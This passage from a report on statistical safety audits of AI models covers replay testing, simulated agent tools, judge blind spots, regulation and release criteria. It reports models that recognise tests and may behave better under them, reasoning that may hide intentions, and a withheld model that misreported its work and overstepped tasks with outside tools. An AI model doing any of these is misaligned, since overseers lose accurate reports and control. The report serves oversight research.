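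The sample also left out business accounts, API customers, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats. People may be more likely to ask sensitive questions in a Temporary Chat, so some of the riskiest prompts could be missing. A developer needs both targeted tests, which OpenAI recommends for rare but severe harms, and replay, which it recommends for the range of problems that ordinary traffic will produce.

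### Long conversations and agents

Deployment simulation normally generates only one new answer per conversation. In early trials, OpenAI's researchers found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns. But an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on the results of earlier ones. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

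OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked wrong 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also gave misbehavior rates close to the real ones. This is good evidence that realistic tests of coding agents are possible, at least for a developer with such complete records.

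Long tasks still limit how many tries a tester can run. Bounding the failure probability of a ten-hour task at 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs, or 30,000 hours of agent time. With a hundred clean runs, the bound is 3%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff used a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in ways the pre-release tests had not covered, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. It reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behavior in use. Limited release with close monitoring is probably the best answer to failures that appear only in long tasks, but it works only if the first failures are mild enough to learn from.

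### Failures the judge can't see

If a judge never flags a rare kind of harm, drawing more samples or spot-checking the answers it passed won't reliably reveal that harm. It helps to have a signal that doesn't depend on the judge's definition of harm.

OpenAI uses models to search past conversations for signs that the user became unhappier, then check for anything ChatGPT did wrong that might explain it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for model behavior. This method can find problems that nobody had defined in advance, but it will tend to miss harm that pleases the user, such as agreement with a delusion or useful instructions for a weapon.

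Deception is especially hard to judge because an answer can look fine unless the judge knows what the model was trying to do. OpenAI's graders read the model's written reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see. When the researchers repeated their forecasts with public conversations, the average error for misaligned behavior was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be chance. They warn that the reasoning may become less informative if future models write less of it down or learn to hide their intentions.

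### Changes after release

Developers often edit the system prompt, add tools or adjust filters after release, and any of these changes can make the audit outdated. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, though users' requests also changed over time.

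Developers can treat every such change as a small release and rerun a fixed test. A test of about 3,000 answers would probably catch a rise in the average failure rate to 1 in 1,000. Generating those answers costs about $36 at the answer length and token price used earlier, so a developer can afford the test after every edit. It won't detect a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, and it can't protect people who use altered copies of an open model.

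### Models that recognize tests

When a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, drawing more answers doesn't correct the bias. Even 10,000 answers to an obvious test prompt only give a precise estimate of the model's behavior on such prompts.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were tests. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Many prompts in many-sample experiments come from StrongREJECT, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled StrongREJECT records as tests at least 90% of the time.

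Models may also distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal values of six models and found a signal in each that separated the two with a score above 70%.

OpenAI's researchers found an even sharper contrast with GPT-5.2. When they asked a separate copy of the model to classify its records, it recognized nearly all of the traditional tests:

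| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning shows that the model thinks its alignment is being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution". The gap between the two columns shows that a model often doesn't mention a test while working, even when it can recognize the test if asked. It may not have noticed the test, or it may have noticed without writing that down.

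Recognizing a test matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence for that is less complete. OpenAI says that awareness of testing has already affected alignment test results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can be optimistic upper bounds. But Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences, so the bias could also go the other way.

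Replaying real conversations is the most convincing remedy so far, since GPT-5.2 classified replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, whereas before a release the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation strongly affects how real it looks, and that regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. The effect may be smaller between successive models from one company, but the developer should check this before assuming that the new model can't recognize a replay.

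An outside auditor can ask the target model, in a separate conversation, whether each audit prompt looks like a test, then compare failure rates between the prompts that do and those that don't. The fairest comparison is between test-like and natural wordings of the same request. If the model fails on 1 in 10,000 answers to the test-like wording and 1 in 1,000 answers to the natural one, the audit should report the second figure as the better guide to real use. Such a gap would not prove that the model deliberately behaved better when it suspected a test, because different wordings can change the failure probability for other reasons.

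### Who can run these audits

| The auditor's access | What the auditor can measure | What the auditor can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Failures of the whole system at the settings customers get | Separate the model's refusals from the filters' work, unless the interface marks blocked requests |
| Text and token probabilities | How likely a particular answer was, as well | Inspect internal values or build a less safe variant |
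| Weights | Much rarer failures, using searches such as PDPS and importance sampling | Test the live filters or real traffic without the developer's help |

An auditor without real traffic can use WildChat, but it is a weaker substitute. OpenAI's forecasts from it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, which is better than chance but too unreliable to base a release decision on. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, so it may work less well for other companies' models or for agents.

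Account suspensions can end an outside audit early. If the filter blocks 5% of the auditor's requests and the provider suspends accounts after three blocks, the account will last about 60 requests on average. The auditor therefore needs both permission and an account that the provider won't suspend automatically. That account still has to run behind the normal filters, or the audit will measure a different product. With permission, the auditor can also run a short test from an ordinary account to check that the suspension rule works. If the provider suspends an account partway through the audit, the auditor should report the smaller sample and not count the missing answers as safe.

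Independence also depends on who controls the prompts and the findings. A developer that pays for an audit could narrow its scope, delay publication or hire someone less demanding next time. The developer's servers record every prompt the auditor sends, so even secret prompts can end up in training data. The contract should forbid training on the prompts until the retest is over, let the auditor choose some tests without the developer's approval, and specify what the auditor may publish.

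### What current rules ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also recognize the importance of continuously checking that their safeguards work.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers have to match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model, for example by adjusting computing time, tools and further training. For a many-sample audit, this suggests setting N to at least the number of tries a serious misuser could make.

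Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless they have already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal values, token scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That access would be enough for most of the search methods that outside auditors can't use today.

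The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, according to its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies can comply with the underlying law, the AI Act, in other ways. The European Commission can begin enforcing that law on August 2, 2026, including by demanding access to models or recalling them (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

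Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement that includes audits and outside evaluations. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

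These milestones don't include a testing method, sample size or level of access, so an audit could mean anything from reviewing documents to sampling millions of answers. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the government's AI task force, suggests in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance. Reporting to the board would give auditors some independence from the managers who want to release a model, but the company would still pay them.

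### Deciding whether to release

A developer should set the limit before the retest and compare it with the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the central estimate. Suppose the rule in the earlier example was that fewer than 15% of harmful prompts may fail in 1,000 tries. With 200 prompts, the interval around the measured 12% runs from 8% to 17%, so we can't conclude that the model meets the rule. With the same result on 600 prompts, the interval would be 9.6% to 14.8%, and the model would pass.

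The limit also has to cover more than one measure, because a model can improve overall and still get worse in a way that matters. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond the task without asking, sometimes by using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

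Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that there was a trade-off between staying within the task and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up too easily. The new model was less lazy, but it didn't quite meet the company's standard for safety and alignment. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of later models instead of releasing this one.

The case shows that internal tests can stop a commercially important release, and that comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal a problem that doesn't appear in capability scores. It is weaker evidence of how strict the standard is, because Jain's account includes no failure rates or limits. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI said in November that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, as part of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough.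 The company said this slows releases but gives it more confidence in them.

### What an audit report should state

Another tester should be able to repeat the audit from the report, and a reader should be able to see how far its result extends. These entries continue the invented example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, with their sources and types of harm, none used for training or choosing a checkpoint |
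| Settings | Model version and date, system prompt, temperature 1, no token cutoff, reasoning on, filters off |
| N and search method | 1,000 answers per harmful prompt by plain sampling and one per harmless prompt, single questions only |
| Judge error | The judge's version, its precision and sensitivity on these answers, and how many answers people read |
| Failures | 24 of 200 prompts and 100 confirmed unsafe answers, 77 of them from one prompt, with severity ratings |
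| Bounds | ASR@1,000 of 12% (interval 8% to 17%), and a failure probability below about 0.3% for each prompt with no failures |
| Over-refusal | 22 of 400 harmless prompts refused, compared with 8 before hardening |
| Access | Weights and token probabilities but no real traffic, who paid for the audit, and who approved publication |

The bound in the sixth row is calculated as if the judge caught every unsafe output on those prompts, so the report should adjust it for the judge's measured sensitivity. The report should also list the searches that found nothing and any runs the testers discarded, with the reasons. For example, if the developer ran five retests and published only the best, the report should include the number of retests.
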